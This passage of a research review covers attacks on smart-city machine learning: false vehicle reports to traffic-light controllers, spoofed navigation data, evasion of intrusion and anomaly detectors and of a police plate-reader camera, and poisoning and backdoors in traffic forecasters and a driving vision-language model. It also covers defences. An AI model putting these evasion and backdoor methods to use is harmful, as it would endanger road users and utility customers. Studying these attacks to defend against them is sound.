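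Both forecasts made without the detector are lower than the false readings, because the networks process the slowdown as the start of a jam and predict that it will get worse. A forecast that repeated the false 58.6 mph would have given 5.1 minutes, closer to the truth than the adversarially trained network and almost as close as VetTraffic. Simple forecasts have drawbacks in normal use, but a traffic centre could run one alongside the network and investigate when the two differ sharply.

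Zhang considers a 26% increase in forecast travel time enough to make a navigation service reroute drivers. The increase here is about 70 seconds, so whether a service would reroute them depends on how long the next-best route takes. The study didn't connect the forecasts to a route planner.

### A false queue at a Cologne junction

A wrong forecast influences traffic only if someone or something acts on it. A signal controller acts on its data every few seconds.

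Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, attacked a neural network that controlled the traffic lights in a simulation of a real junction in Cologne. The network receives the queue length and the first vehicle's waiting time for each of eight lanes. Every ten seconds, it picks one of eight combinations of green lights that don't conflict. It had learned by trial and error to reduce queues and waiting times.

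The numbers come from V2I reports. The attacker can falsify reports only for the northern approach and can only add vehicles, up to ten in each of its two lanes. Saleh and colleagues compared several ways to choose the false numbers:

| Attack | What the attacker must know | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.3 s |
| Add a random number of vehicles | Nothing | 9.8 s |
| Choose the number with a surrogate model | Traffic on the northern approach and the state of the lights | 15.4 s |
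| Always report the maximum | Nothing | 17.5 s |
| Choose the number with the real network's parameters | Everything about the network | 17.0 s |

The last row comes from a separate set of runs, in which the surrogate attack caused a wait of 16.4 seconds, so the differences among the last three attacks are small. Random inflation may do less damage because it adds fewer vehicles on average. With the limit doubled to twenty vehicles per lane, it caused a wait of 16.2 seconds, about the same as the surrogate attack with ten.

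The surrogate predicted the controller's choice correctly 79% of the time, compared with 99% for one trained on all 16 numbers. Attacks using the more accurate surrogate made waits only about a second longer than attacks using the other, and they were slightly less effective with the higher limit. A more accurate surrogate helps little because the attacker can only increase the reported queue.

The false queue mainly delays traffic on the other approaches. The northern approach's share of green time rose from 46% to 66%. Its average wait fell slightly, from 2.2 seconds to 1.7, while the average wait on the other three approaches rose from 3.2 seconds to 14.8. An attacker could use a false queue to get through a junction faster or to disrupt it.

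The controller in the table was unusually easy to attack. Saleh and colleagues trained five more controllers in the same way, and the surrogate attack raised their average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds. None of the five reached the first controller's 15.4 seconds.

Even under attack, the neural controller did better than a fixed timetable, which produced a mean wait of 38.9 seconds at this junction. Switching to that timetable in response to the attack would have increased delays. A better-designed timetable might narrow the gap.

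### Why the reports are the weak point

Suppose a traffic-light controller has no neural network and gives green to the longest queue. Three cars are waiting to the north and eight to the east. If a false report adds ten cars to the north, the controller gives green to the north. It has applied its rule correctly, and a perfectly robust network with the same aim would also choose the north.

The network's own weaknesses matter more when the attacker has wider access. When Saleh and colleagues let an attacker with full knowledge of the network change any of the 16 numbers in either direction, the mean wait rose to 56.4 seconds. Limiting what one sender can report on therefore protected the junction far more than keeping the network secret.

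A system without a neural controller had failed in a similar way eight years earlier. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, studied I-SIG, a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation that calculates signal timings from vehicles' reports of their position and speed. In tests at real junctions in Arizona and California, I-SIG had reduced total delay by 26.6%. In simulation, false reports from a single vehicle increased the delay by up to 68.1%. Together, these give

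$$(1 - 0.266) \times (1 + 0.681) \approx 1.234,$$

so the attacked system caused 23.4% more delay than having no such system at all.

I-SIG's planning method is optimal in theory, but the roadside computers were too slow to run it in full, so they planned only two stages of the signal cycle ahead. The system gave priority to serving every vehicle within those two stages. A single vehicle that falsely reported a late arrival time could therefore extend the green light for an almost empty road.

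The second flaw was in how I-SIG estimated the number of waiting cars that don't send reports. It found the farthest connected vehicle that had stopped and assumed that a queue filled the road in front of it. One false position could therefore add a line of nonexistent cars to the estimate. In simulations with 25% to 75% of vehicles connected, attacks on this estimate increased total delay by 133% to 193%. Left-turn queues eventually spilled into the through lanes and blocked them. During the jam, 22% of vehicles took more than seven minutes for a trip that normally takes half a minute.

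In the Cologne study, Saleh and colleagues assume that an attacker needs either several false identities or control of a device that reports the whole queue. They don't claim that one authenticated vehicle could pass for ten. With I-SIG's estimation method, however, one vehicle was enough.

Digital signatures didn't stop the attack on I-SIG, because they verify who sent a message but not whether its contents are true, and the attacker used a real vehicle with a valid certificate.

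### Checking reports against the road

Chen and colleagues suggested checking the reports against sensors that the city controls, such as the detectors already buried at the stop line. In *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, Shen, Wan and colleagues developed this idea for cameras and roadside LiDARs. However, a traffic camera covers only about 100 metres, while vehicles' reports arrive from 300 metres or more, so an attacker can claim a position beyond the camera's range.

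The detector first verifies the vehicles that the cameras cover. It then works outwards with a standard model of how drivers follow each other:

$$s = v\tau + d$$

Here $s$ is the normal gap to the vehicle ahead, $v$ is the speed, $\tau$ is the driver's reaction time and $d$ is the stopping distance. At 15 metres per second, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a stopping distance of 8 metres, the gap should be about 30 metres. The software treats a vehicle as suspicious if it reports a very different position or speed, then calculates the signal plan with and without that vehicle to find out whether its report makes delays worse.

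In simulation, this method detected at least 95% of the false reports from the two I-SIG attacks, with a false-positive rate below 7%. If the controller only ignores suspicious reports, a false positive does little harm, because other vehicles still provide data. Revoking certificates would be harder to justify at that rate, because some honest drivers would lose theirs.

The city's own sensors can also be attacked. *Securing Intelligent Intersections*, a thesis at the University of California, Irvine, simulated false signals in loop detectors and found that they cut the number of vehicles getting through a junction by up to 30%. Checking the detectors' readings against a second kind of sensor helps most when the attacker would have to interfere with that sensor separately.

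A traffic centre still has to run the lights after it learns that some readings are false. *MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a generative model to reconstruct the missing or corrupted values from the remaining ones. In simulations with a quarter or half of the sensors missing, average travel times were 12.75% lower than with an earlier defence. The method depends on a separate detector to identify false readings.

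Reconstruction isn't always better than ignoring the sensors. Li and colleagues tested two controllers on five simulated traffic datasets with half of the sensors missing. In five of the ten combinations, a fixed timetable gave shorter travel times than MDRC. At the Cologne junction, however, the fixed timetable was much worse. A city would have to test in advance whether a fixed timetable is a good fallback for a particular junction.

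The team also connected the system to real roadside radars and a commercial signal controller for about nine hours to test whether the parts work together, but this run didn't test whether they withstand an attack. Reconstruction and control together need an estimated 38 milliseconds out of every second, so speed isn't an obstacle.

### Cyclists who weren't there

In 2020, the Dutch security researchers Wesley Neelen and Rik van Duijn found that they could influence real traffic lights by imitating the data smartphone apps send when a cyclist is approaching. According to *Hacking Traffic Lights*, the summary of their conference talk, the method worked on two platforms and from any location. The false data turned cyclists' lights green at once or shortened the wait, while other lights at the junction turned red.

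More than ten municipalities had connected lights to these platforms. DutchNews.nl's *Ethical hackers do not give green light to smart traffic app* (2020) quotes Neelen as saying the lights "did not check if we were who we were supposed to be". The operators took the apps offline to improve them.

The usual safety system still prevented conflicting green lights, so the false cyclists could cause delay but not direct streams of traffic into each other. Neelen thought it would be more serious if someone could imitate an ambulance and get green lights all the way, but the pair had no indication that this was possible. They didn't try to create a jam, so their test did not measure how much delay an attacker could cause.

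### A traffic jam in a handcart

Navigation apps get much of their traffic data from users' phones, so anyone can send them false data without breaking into a sensor.

*Exploiting Social Navigation* (2014) describes the first attack of this kind on Waze, a navigation app that Google had recently bought. Simulated users created false traffic jams that changed the routes the app offered to drivers. A year later, *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015) reported a larger test with 1,000 virtual vehicles on a secluded highway in rural Texas. The false congestion appeared on Waze within five minutes and lasted the whole test. It didn't appear on Google Maps, although false reports of accidents and construction did.

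In the best-known case, the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart with 99 smartphones slowly through Berlin, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam. He published a video of this in 2020 and needed no software tricks. Weckert told Android Authority in *One year, 99 phones* (2020) that the idea came from a May Day demonstration, where a crowd on foot had made a jam appear on the map although there were no cars nearby. Others later repeated the trick, in one case with only 20 phones.

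Japan Media Arts Festival's *24th Art Division Social Impact Award* describes the street turning from green to red on the map, which led cars to take another route. Nobody published a count of the diverted cars, and Weckert kept the date secret. Google replied that it loved "seeing creative uses of Google Maps". The service accepted the false data that day, but the project doesn't show whether it would do so now.

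### When false travel times cause real jams

A false jam can create a real one somewhere else. Traffic engineers often estimate the travel time on a road with the formula

$$W = f\left(1 + b\left(\frac{n}{c}\right)^{p}\right),$$

where $f$ is the time on an empty road, $n$ is the number of vehicles and $c$ is the road's capacity. The customary values for the other two parameters are $b = 0.15$ and $p = 4$.

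Suppose 1,000 cars use a main road that has a capacity of 1,000 and takes 10 minutes to drive when empty. At that volume, each trip takes 11.5 minutes. Another 200 cars use a side road that has a capacity of 400 and takes 11 minutes when empty, and their trips take 11.1 minutes. False sensor readings then show a jam on the main road, and 600 of its drivers switch to the side road. The 400 who stay take 10 minutes, but the side road now carries 800 cars, twice its capacity, and each trip there takes 37 minutes. The average trip across both roads rises from 11.4 minutes to 28.

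*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2026) uses the same formula to simulate an attacker who falsifies travel times and a detector meant to identify the false data. The detector receives only the travel times that drivers get, and it has to distinguish false jams from the real ones that the false data causes.

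A detector trained on known attacks would be easy to evade once an attacker studied it. Eghtesad and colleagues therefore train the attacker and the detector in turn. The attacker learns the most damaging response to the current detectors, then the detector learns the best response to the current attackers. They repeat this until neither side gains much by changing. At that point, called a Nash equilibrium, the damage is limited even if the attacker knows the detection strategy.

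In a model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 24 junctions and 76 road segments, the worst attack increased total travel time by 38%. In two artificial networks, the increases were 35% and 24%. The new detector kept travel times 4% to 34% lower than the best alternative defence did.

Even with the best detector, the attacker caused a 38% increase in Sioux Falls. The simulated attacker was unrealistically powerful, since it knew every vehicle's location and destination and could change the reported time on every road. But the simulation also favored the defender, because a correct alarm ended the attack immediately and the number of vehicles on each route varied by only 0.05% between runs. In a real city, rain, accidents and football matches change traffic far more than that, which makes an attack harder to distinguish from normal variation.

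### How far simulation can be trusted

The simulations differ in how much of the real system they include. Chen's team ran the actual I-SIG software on the map of a real junction, using traffic they had filmed and counted for an hour, so their results are good evidence of how the software would respond to the false reports. Zhang used real sensor recordings, but these recordings can't show how drivers would have responded to the wrong forecast. The Cologne study used calibrated traffic at only one junction, so it couldn't show whether neighbouring signals would contain or spread the disruption.

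Neural signal control is still mostly limited to simulation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports that a neural controller reduced average delay by 11% to 32% compared with a well-tuned conventional one, but also lists obstacles to using it on real roads. A controller trained on a single traffic pattern did worse when demand changed substantially. A city that installs a neural controller may therefore add safeguards that the research versions tested in attacks lack.

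Simulated drivers also follow the model's rules, whereas real drivers give up on a red light that never changes, turn around or phone the police. Staff at a traffic centre may also notice on camera that a reported queue doesn't exist. These reactions could shorten a jam or make it worse, for example if frustrated drivers block the junction.

None of these published tests shows false data causing a measured jam on real streets. The Dutch traffic lights, Waze and Google Maps all accepted false data, but nobody measured how much delay it caused. The large delays all come from simulations in which the researchers assumed that the false data would get in.

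Measuring the delay that false sensor reports would cause in a real city, without causing it, is an unsolved problem. Researchers could run a copy of a traffic centre's software on live data, add false reports to the copy and record where its decisions differ from the real ones. But the real traffic would not respond to the copy's decisions, so after a few minutes the two sets of decisions would no longer be comparable.

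## Can attackers slip past the networks that watch a city's devices, utilities and streets?

Cities also use neural networks for security monitoring. Intrusion detectors examine the data that water meters, cameras and other connected devices exchange. Anomaly detectors compare readings from water plants and power grids with their normal patterns. Roadside cameras recognise passing vehicles and record them for the police.

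### What an intrusion detector receives

Networks carry data in small units called packets. Many intrusion detectors receive only a numerical summary of these packets, not their contents. To produce it, software groups the packets that two devices exchange into a flow and describes the flow in a few numbers, such as its duration and the number of packets in each direction.

Some detectors learn from labelled examples of normal traffic and known attacks. Others learn from normal traffic alone, often with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. After training, it rebuilds normal traffic well and unfamiliar traffic badly. The software raises an alarm if the difference between the input $x$ and the rebuilt version $\hat{x}$ exceeds a threshold $\lambda$:

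$$\|x - \hat{x}\| > \lambda$$

The threshold also determines the number of false alarms. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) sets its autoencoder's threshold at the 95th percentile of errors on normal training data, so the autoencoder flags about one normal sample in twenty. On a network with 100,000 normal samples a day, that would be about 5,000 false alarms. Lowering the threshold would add more, so an operator can't keep lowering it until no attack gets through.

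### Why packets are harder to alter than pixels

An image is still a valid image after someone brightens a few pixels. A packet that breaks the rules of its protocol may never reach its destination, and one that follows the rules may no longer do any damage. The numbers in a flow summary also depend on each other. For example,

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{packets sent} + \text{packets returned}}{\text{duration}}.$$

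If a device sends 10 packets and gets 8 back in two seconds, the rate is 9 packets per second. An attack designed for images might lower the rate to 6 and leave everything else unchanged, but no real flow has those values. To get a rate of 6 with the same packets, the flow would have to last three seconds, and the longer duration might look suspicious.

Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, sort the features of a flow by how much control an outside attacker has over them:

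| Control | Features |
|---|---|
| Direct | Duration, packets sent, bytes sent |
| Indirect, through the features above | Total packets, total bytes, packets per second |
| None | Packets and bytes returned, protocol, port numbers |

Bunzel and Siwakoti tested an attack using PANDA, a published method that turns 235 network packets into a grayscale image with one row per packet. The attack altered only the columns that encode the time between packets, and it changed the autoencoder's score as intended. But when they saved the altered image as packets and read them back, the score returned almost to its original, malicious value. Saving the packets undid much of the change because saved timestamps must be whole microseconds and must move forward.

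This also makes their two proposed defences hard to judge. One caught 99.7% of the altered samples with only two false alarms in 39,058, though it caught no more than 28% of two kinds of attack on a smart bulb. Those samples existed only in the computer's memory. The other defence caught 98.6% of samples that had been through the packet format, but they had lost much of their ability to evade detection in the process. Neither test measured how well the defence would detect real packets that still fool the autoencoder. The attacker also didn't know about either defence.

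### An attack that respects the constraints

Debicha and colleagues built the constraints into their attack. It moves the three features the attacker directly controls towards the average for normal traffic, and pulls any impossible value back into the allowed range, as PGD's projection step does for pixels.

The team used two public collections of traffic from laboratory networks, ToN-IoT and BoT-IoT, and split each evenly between the defender and the attacker. The attacker trained surrogate models and relied on attacks that fooled them also fooling the defender's detectors. The detectors all used nearest-neighbour or tree-based methods instead of neural networks. These methods need less computing power and often work well on tables of numbers.

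Before the attack, precision and detection rates were above 90%. After it, one detector's success against floods from many devices fell from 100% to 14% on BoT-IoT and from 96% to 38% on ToN-IoT. Detection of backdoor attacks, which here means hidden remote access to a device rather than behaviour planted in a model, fell from over 90% to under 10%. These worst cases are not typical, since the four detectors still caught between 49% and 64% of the altered attacks when averaged over the surrogates.

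An outsider attacking a real city would probably do worse. The attacker's half of the data came from the same laboratory network as the defender's, and the two sides' models performed almost identically. An outsider would have to build the surrogate model from a guess at the city's network traffic.

It is also uncertain whether the altered attacks would still work. The average change in duration was about a second or less, but even that can slow a flood. If 1,000 packets take 1.5 seconds to arrive instead of half a second, the rate drops from 2,000 packets per second to 667. The study measured whether the detectors missed the altered flows, not whether a victim's device would still have failed. It also kept the number of returned packets fixed, although a device that receives more packets may well send more back.

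The proposed defence puts a filter in front of the detector that combines the votes of thirteen small models that each use one feature. Across all pairs of surrogate and detector, the filter raised the average detection rate from 54% to 66% or 69%, depending on how it counted the votes. In one pairing, detection fell from 50% to 39%, which is odd because a filter in front of a detector should only add to what the detector catches. The team reports no false-alarm rate for the filter and tested it only against the kind of attack used to train it.

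### Changing only the timing

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) describes an attack on industrial networks that changes only when packets are sent, not their contents or order. Detectors often summarise traffic in fixed time windows. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when it counts more than 100 packets in a ten-second window. A burst of 120 packets inside one window triggers the alarm, but the same burst split evenly across two windows counts as 60 in each and raises no alarm.

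The attacker doesn't need to know the model or query it. In tests on three types of detector, one of them a neural network, the attack weakened detection of flows with many packets and hardly affected the rest. A comparison attack that could query the detector succeeded more often, but it needed many queries for each window, which an operator might notice.

Other recent studies are also more careful about what counts as evasion. *NetGuise* (2026) normally counts an altered flow that breaks a protocol rule as a failure. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri et al., 2026) changed features without applying such rules, so it treats the result as a weakness of the model, not as proof that anyone could send the traffic. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) restricted the changes but warns that a real attacker still might not be able to produce the resulting traffic.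 It adds that a test containing only attacks can't measure false alarms, because every alarm is correct by definition.

A test of the whole attack is still missing. It would send altered traffic through a network of real devices and measure both whether the detector missed it and whether it still did damage. Researchers have not yet worked out how to do this on a city's network, where nobody can risk knocking out the devices.

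### How a water plant's readings check each other

In a utility, physics links the readings. The level $h$ of a tank with surface area $A$ changes according to

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}}}{A},$$

where $q_{\text{in}}$ and $q_{\text{out}}$ are the flows in and out. If 50 litres enter a 100-square-metre tank each second and 30 leave, the level rises by 72 cm an hour. An attacker who makes the level sensor report no change contradicts the flow meters, and an anomaly detector can pick up the contradiction.

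Researchers often test such detectors on data from SWaT, a small working model of a water treatment plant. *SRLR* (2025) describes the data as seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks, recorded from 51 sensors and actuators. About 12% of the test samples come from attacks, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of about 88%. A high detection rate can also be misleading. In *SRLR*'s comparison on a power grid's frequency control system, a neural detector called DAGMM caught every attack sample, but about five in six of its alarms were false.

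These detectors also rely on the "normal" days in their training data being free of attacks. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) compares eleven of them on SWaT after contaminating that data, a form of poisoning.

### When the readings are false but consistent

An attacker who controls both the commands to a machine and the readings that come back can avoid the contradiction. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) simulates this for a simplified fluoridation process. In outline, the attacker changes a command by $\Delta u$ and subtracts the expected effect from the reading. The control room then receives

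$$y_{\text{reported}} = y_{\text{normal}} + G(\Delta u) - \hat{G}(\Delta u),$$

where $G$ is the plant's real response and $\hat{G}$ is the attacker's model of it. If the model is perfect, the last two terms cancel and the reading looks completely normal. No detector that receives only these signals can then notice the attack. A model that is wrong by 10% leaves a trace: a real change of 10 units shows up as a change of 1.

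The study compares two conventional ways to find such traces. CUSUM adds up the differences $r_t$ between expected and reported readings, after subtracting an allowance $b$ for noise:

$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + |r_t| - b\big)$$

If the trace is 1 and the allowance is 1.2, the CUSUM sum stays at zero however long the attack lasts. With an allowance of 0.8, it grows by 0.2 with each reading, but ordinary noise may also set off alarms. The other method, PASAD, learns a signal's usual pattern over time and measures how far recent readings depart from it. PASAD was more reliable than CUSUM, especially when the attacker's model was imperfect and the sensors were noisy. CUSUM depended more on its settings and did worse against gradual attacks. The study leaves more sophisticated machine-learning detectors to future work.

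A measurement outside the attacker's control, such as a water sample tested by hand, would reveal the deception. The study's survey of real incidents found that water plants are highly exposed, but that manual intervention has so far prevented contamination.

### Attacking a chain of decisions

Control systems often combine several models, and an attacker may need to fool more than one. Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, propose a way to calculate the best sequence of attacks. They represent the system as a set of states with possible actions in each. If the attacker tries to cause action $a^\dagger$ in state $s$, the chance of moving to state $s'$ is

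$$\tilde{T}(s, a^\dagger, s') = \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[a^\dagger \to s'] + (1-\alpha)\,P(s' \mid s).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the chance that the manipulation works, and $\mathbb{1}[a^\dagger \to s']$ is 1 if the chosen action leads to $s'$ and 0 otherwise. If the manipulation fails, the system behaves as it normally would, which $P$ describes.

The paper's example is a self-driving car that the attacker wants to stop. Suppose the attacker gets one attempt at each step. Slowing the car works 90% of the time, but then bringing it to a full stop works only 20% of the time, so this route succeeds 18% of the time. Getting the car into its parking state works 50% of the time and stopping it from there works 80% of the time, so this route succeeds 40% of the time. The second route is more likely to succeed even though its first step is harder, so a defender who tests only the models in use at the first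 step would misjudge the risk.

The same reasoning could apply to pumps and valves, but Choi and colleagues haven't tested it there. Their November 2026 paper, a work in progress, offers a method for planning attacks. It includes no utility data, no attack on a working system and no detector, and it doesn't resolve how to redesign the sequence of states to make it harder to exploit.

### A patterned car and a police camera

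The best-known recent attempt to evade the networks that monitor a city involved a 2009 Toyota Yaris. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, makes cameras that photograph passing vehicles and let police search the records. Flock says more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use its technology. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) also cites the advocacy group DeFlock's count of over 130,000 AI-powered plate readers on US streets.

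At the Def Con security conference in August 2026, the researcher Bill Swearingen drove a Toyota Yaris wrapped in a computer-generated pattern past a Flock camera. Cluley (2026), in *An "invisible" car?*, reports that the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing. This was a hiding attack on the software, and a person watching the footage would still have seen a car. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), Swearingen had run about 31 million tests and said the patterns could defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried.

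Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* noted that the demonstration was a single test, with no video available yet. After one success in one attempt, the true success rate could still be as low as 5%, at 95% confidence.

In September, Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* gave a more detailed account, covering tests by the YouTube channel Donut Media. The camera classified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with over 90% confidence. Swearingen said that it doesn't save a photo when confidence is below 75%. With the bodywork wrapped, the camera still detected the car, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

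These results make the August test look less general than it first seemed. A body wrap leaves a car's wheels and windows visible, and these help to identify it as a car. The software also has many chances to detect a passing car. In *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software*, Cox (2026) reports that files copied from a Flock camera show that it can produce dozens of images of one vehicle. As with a hidden road sign, a single detection could make the attack fail.

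The copied software detects licence plates separately from vehicles. Swearingen's wrap leaves the plate uncovered because obscuring it is illegal. Flock might therefore be able to counter the wrap by saving a picture whenever the software detects either a plate or a vehicle. Flock could also train its network on the patterns. Cluley reports that Swearingen is keeping the strongest ones offline to prevent this. Neither Cluley nor Carscoops reports a response from Flock.

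### Who is the attacker?

In most of the attacks described so far, better robustness protects the public from someone who means harm. But a person who hides from a plate reader may be a car thief or a resident who doesn't want the police to have a record of their journeys. Swearingen told TechCrunch that privacy is "a fundamental right" and that the patterns let people opt out of tracking. He also has a commercial interest, because his project, noRecognition, offers a crowdfunded line of patterned clothing, according to Fast Company Middle East.

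Supporters of the cameras argue that they help solve crimes. Flock says that it follows federal law and that removing its cameras could increase crime, and it points to rises in car theft, according to *A growing rebellion against Flock cameras* (2026), a summary by Ban the Cams, which campaigns against the cameras. Flock Safety's *statement in response to recent reports* (2025) lists privacy, transparency and accountability among the company's core values. A city that relies on the cameras to find stolen cars has a legitimate reason to want them to keep working against a printed pattern meant to fool them.

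Critics object that the network lets the government follow drivers over time without a warrant. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, cites a Texas sheriff's office that searched data from more than 83,000 cameras looking for a woman suspected of ending her own pregnancy. Cox reports that local police also ran searches for US immigration authorities, including in places that had banned such cooperation. In Alpharetta, Georgia, more than 2,000 agencies had access to the city's records.

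The cameras also make mistakes when no one is attacking them. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* cites a Los Angeles police audit in which 32% of the cars Flock cameras flagged as stolen were false positives. A camera that detected every wrapped car would still make these errors, and it would record more trips for the searches that critics object to.

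A vehicle detector cannot distinguish a thief's wrap from a protester's, so a more robust detector defeats both. Rules on who may search the records, for what reason and for how long could protect the protester without helping the thief. Some cities have decided such rules are not enough. Ban the Cams reports that Dayton, Ohio, covered its cameras after discovering improper searches, including some related to immigration, and that Evanston, Illinois, ended its contract. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Flock safety called its critics ‘terrorists.’* (August 2026) says that Flock began changing some of its policies after months of criticism.

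## What if the attacker reaches the training data?

Traffic patterns change with roadworks, seasons and habits, so a city has to retrain its forecaster on recent readings. Carmakers also retrain their networks on recordings from the road. Much of this data comes from equipment the operator doesn't control. Transport services collect movement data from anyone who agrees to share it, including people who mean harm and people whose devices have been hacked (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*).

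Poisoning the training data does longer-lasting damage than feeding the model false readings during use, which stop doing damage soon after they stop arriving. The error from poisoning ends up in the model's parameters, so the model remains faulty even after an operator finds and repairs the faulty sensor.

The simplest form of poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy, which the operator will probably notice when testing it. A more careful attacker picks a single error, such as classifying flooded roads as dry, and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour alone. Overall accuracy then hardly changes, but a separate test on flooded roads would reveal the problem. A model with a backdoor can pass even that test, because it makes the error only when the input contains a trigger that the operator doesn't know about.

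### Four altered data points

Wang and colleagues start from the model that the attacker would like the operator to end up with. The attack then looks for small changes to the training data that produce it:

$$\min_{x}\; \|S(x)-y^*\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x-\bar{x}\| \le \delta$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the original training set, $x$ is the altered one, $S(x)$ is the model trained on $x$, and $y^*$ is the attacker's chosen model. In each round, the attacker finds the single data point that most influences the model, moves it slightly and retrains the model.

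Ordinary gradients can fail here because transport models often have hard limits, such as a minimum green time. When the solution reaches a limit, its response to the data can change abruptly, as the slope of $|x|$ does at zero. The method therefore calculates the slope separately for each direction in which a data point could move.

The study proves that the attack converges under certain conditions. If $G$ is the squared distance to the chosen model, then after $k$ rounds

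$$G(x^k) \le \left(1-\frac{\sigma}{L}\right)^k G(\bar{x}),$$

where $\sigma$ and $L$ are lower and upper limits on how sharply $G$ curves. If $\sigma/L$ is 0.1, each round removes at least a tenth of what remains, and less than 1% is left after 44 rounds.

The conditions are strict. Some permitted change to the data must be able to produce the chosen model, training must always lead to one definite result, and $G$ must curve upwards in every direction. The study's test, an attack on a support vector machine, doesn't seem to meet the last condition. This classifier here separates two classes with a straight line, and only data points near the line or on the wrong side of it affect its position, so moving a distant point slightly leaves $G$ unchanged.

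The attack worked in that test anyway. The classifier detected lane changes in recordings from the US 101 freeway, using a vehicle's sideways speed and its distance to the vehicle ahead. It originally gave the distance about 1.7 times as much weight as the speed. The attacker wanted equal weights and got them by slightly altering four data points, while an older gradient-based attack stopped early.

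The attacker had to control only four data points, but also had to know the whole training set and the model. The study doesn't report how many lane changes the altered classifier missed, so it shows that an attacker can control a model, but not that this would cause harm on the road. It leaves neural networks to future work because training one repeatedly on the same data can give different results.

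### A backdoor in a traffic forecast

In *BACKTIME*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced backdoors for forecasting networks that use many sensors at once. The attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to a few readings in the training data and overwrites the readings that follow with a chosen false pattern. The network learns to forecast the false pattern after the trigger, so the attacker can later produce that forecast by adding the trigger to live readings. The attack works best at times of day or in conditions that an unpoisoned model also forecasts badly.

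This takes far more data than the lane-change attack. Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, tested BACKTIME and three similar attacks on traffic, weather and electricity data. In the default setting, the attacker controls 30% of the sensors and starts a new alteration at 3% of the time steps. In a network of 307 road sensors with five-minute readings, the attacker would start about nine alterations a day at each of 92 sensors.

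The 3% figure understates the size of the attack. If each alteration covers ten readings, the attacker may rewrite almost a third of an affected sensor's history. Forecasting models also train on overlapping stretches of data, so with twelve readings as input and twelve as output, one ten-reading alteration affects $12+12+10-1 = 33$ training examples.

All this false data gives the defender something to find. A forecaster trained to minimise squared error learns the average of what followed similar histories. Suppose traffic would really have moved at 60 mph after the trigger, but the attacker writes 15, 20 and 25 mph on three occasions. The network learns to forecast 20. If the attacker instead scattered the false values evenly around 60, the average would remain 60 and there would be no backdoor. Obioma and colleagues prove this for an ideally trained forecaster. In simplified notation,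 its forecast after a history $h$ that contains the trigger is

$$\hat{y}(h) = m(h) + d(h),$$

where $m(h)$ is the average of what would really have followed and $d(h)$ is the average change that the attacker made to it. In the example, this is 60 − 40 = 20. An attacker can vary the individual changes but can't let them average out to zero.

The SafeTime defence looks for such recurring changes before training. It compares unusual stretches of data with the same time of day on other days, so that an ordinary rush hour isn't mistaken for an attack. If the forecaster would learn to predict a suspect value, SafeTime replaces that value with an estimate from the other sensors.

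Under the BACKTIME attack, the attacker's forecast appeared 64 percentage points more often with the trigger than without it. SafeTime reduced this difference to about one point. In another test, the attacker could run the complete defence on each candidate poison before choosing one, and SafeTime still identified 351 of the 352 attacked data streams.

SafeTime needs data from most sensors to be free of tampering, since it rebuilds suspect values from the rest. It might also flag a real recurring event as an attack, such as the traffic after home matches at a stadium. In most tests, though, forecasts on clean data became more accurate, so false alarms probably did little harm there.

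### Graffiti and a change of language

In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in DriveVLM, a small vision-language model that answers questions about driving scenes. The trigger combines graffiti on a wall in the picture with a question in another language, such as Chinese instead of English. When both are present, the model gives the output the attacker chose. The attacker had to control between 2.5% and 10% of the training data.

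| Training data poisoned | Success on the smaller model | Success on the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 75% | 75% |
| 5% | 85% | 95% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% |

The change of language triggered the attack far more reliably than the graffiti did. With graffiti alone, the attack succeeded 30% of the time on the smaller model and 12% on the larger one, averaged over the three amounts of data. With language alone, the averages were 85% and 95%. An attacker on the street can paint a wall but normally can't choose the language in which a car's software queries the model, so they control only the weaker part of the trigger.

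Every individual success rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests there may have been only about 20 test cases. An image generator added the graffiti to recorded pictures, so nobody has tested whether real paint on a real wall would work.

Ordinary performance tests might not have revealed the backdoor. The smaller model averaged higher with the attack than without it on five of the seven scores for answer quality, and lower on the other two.

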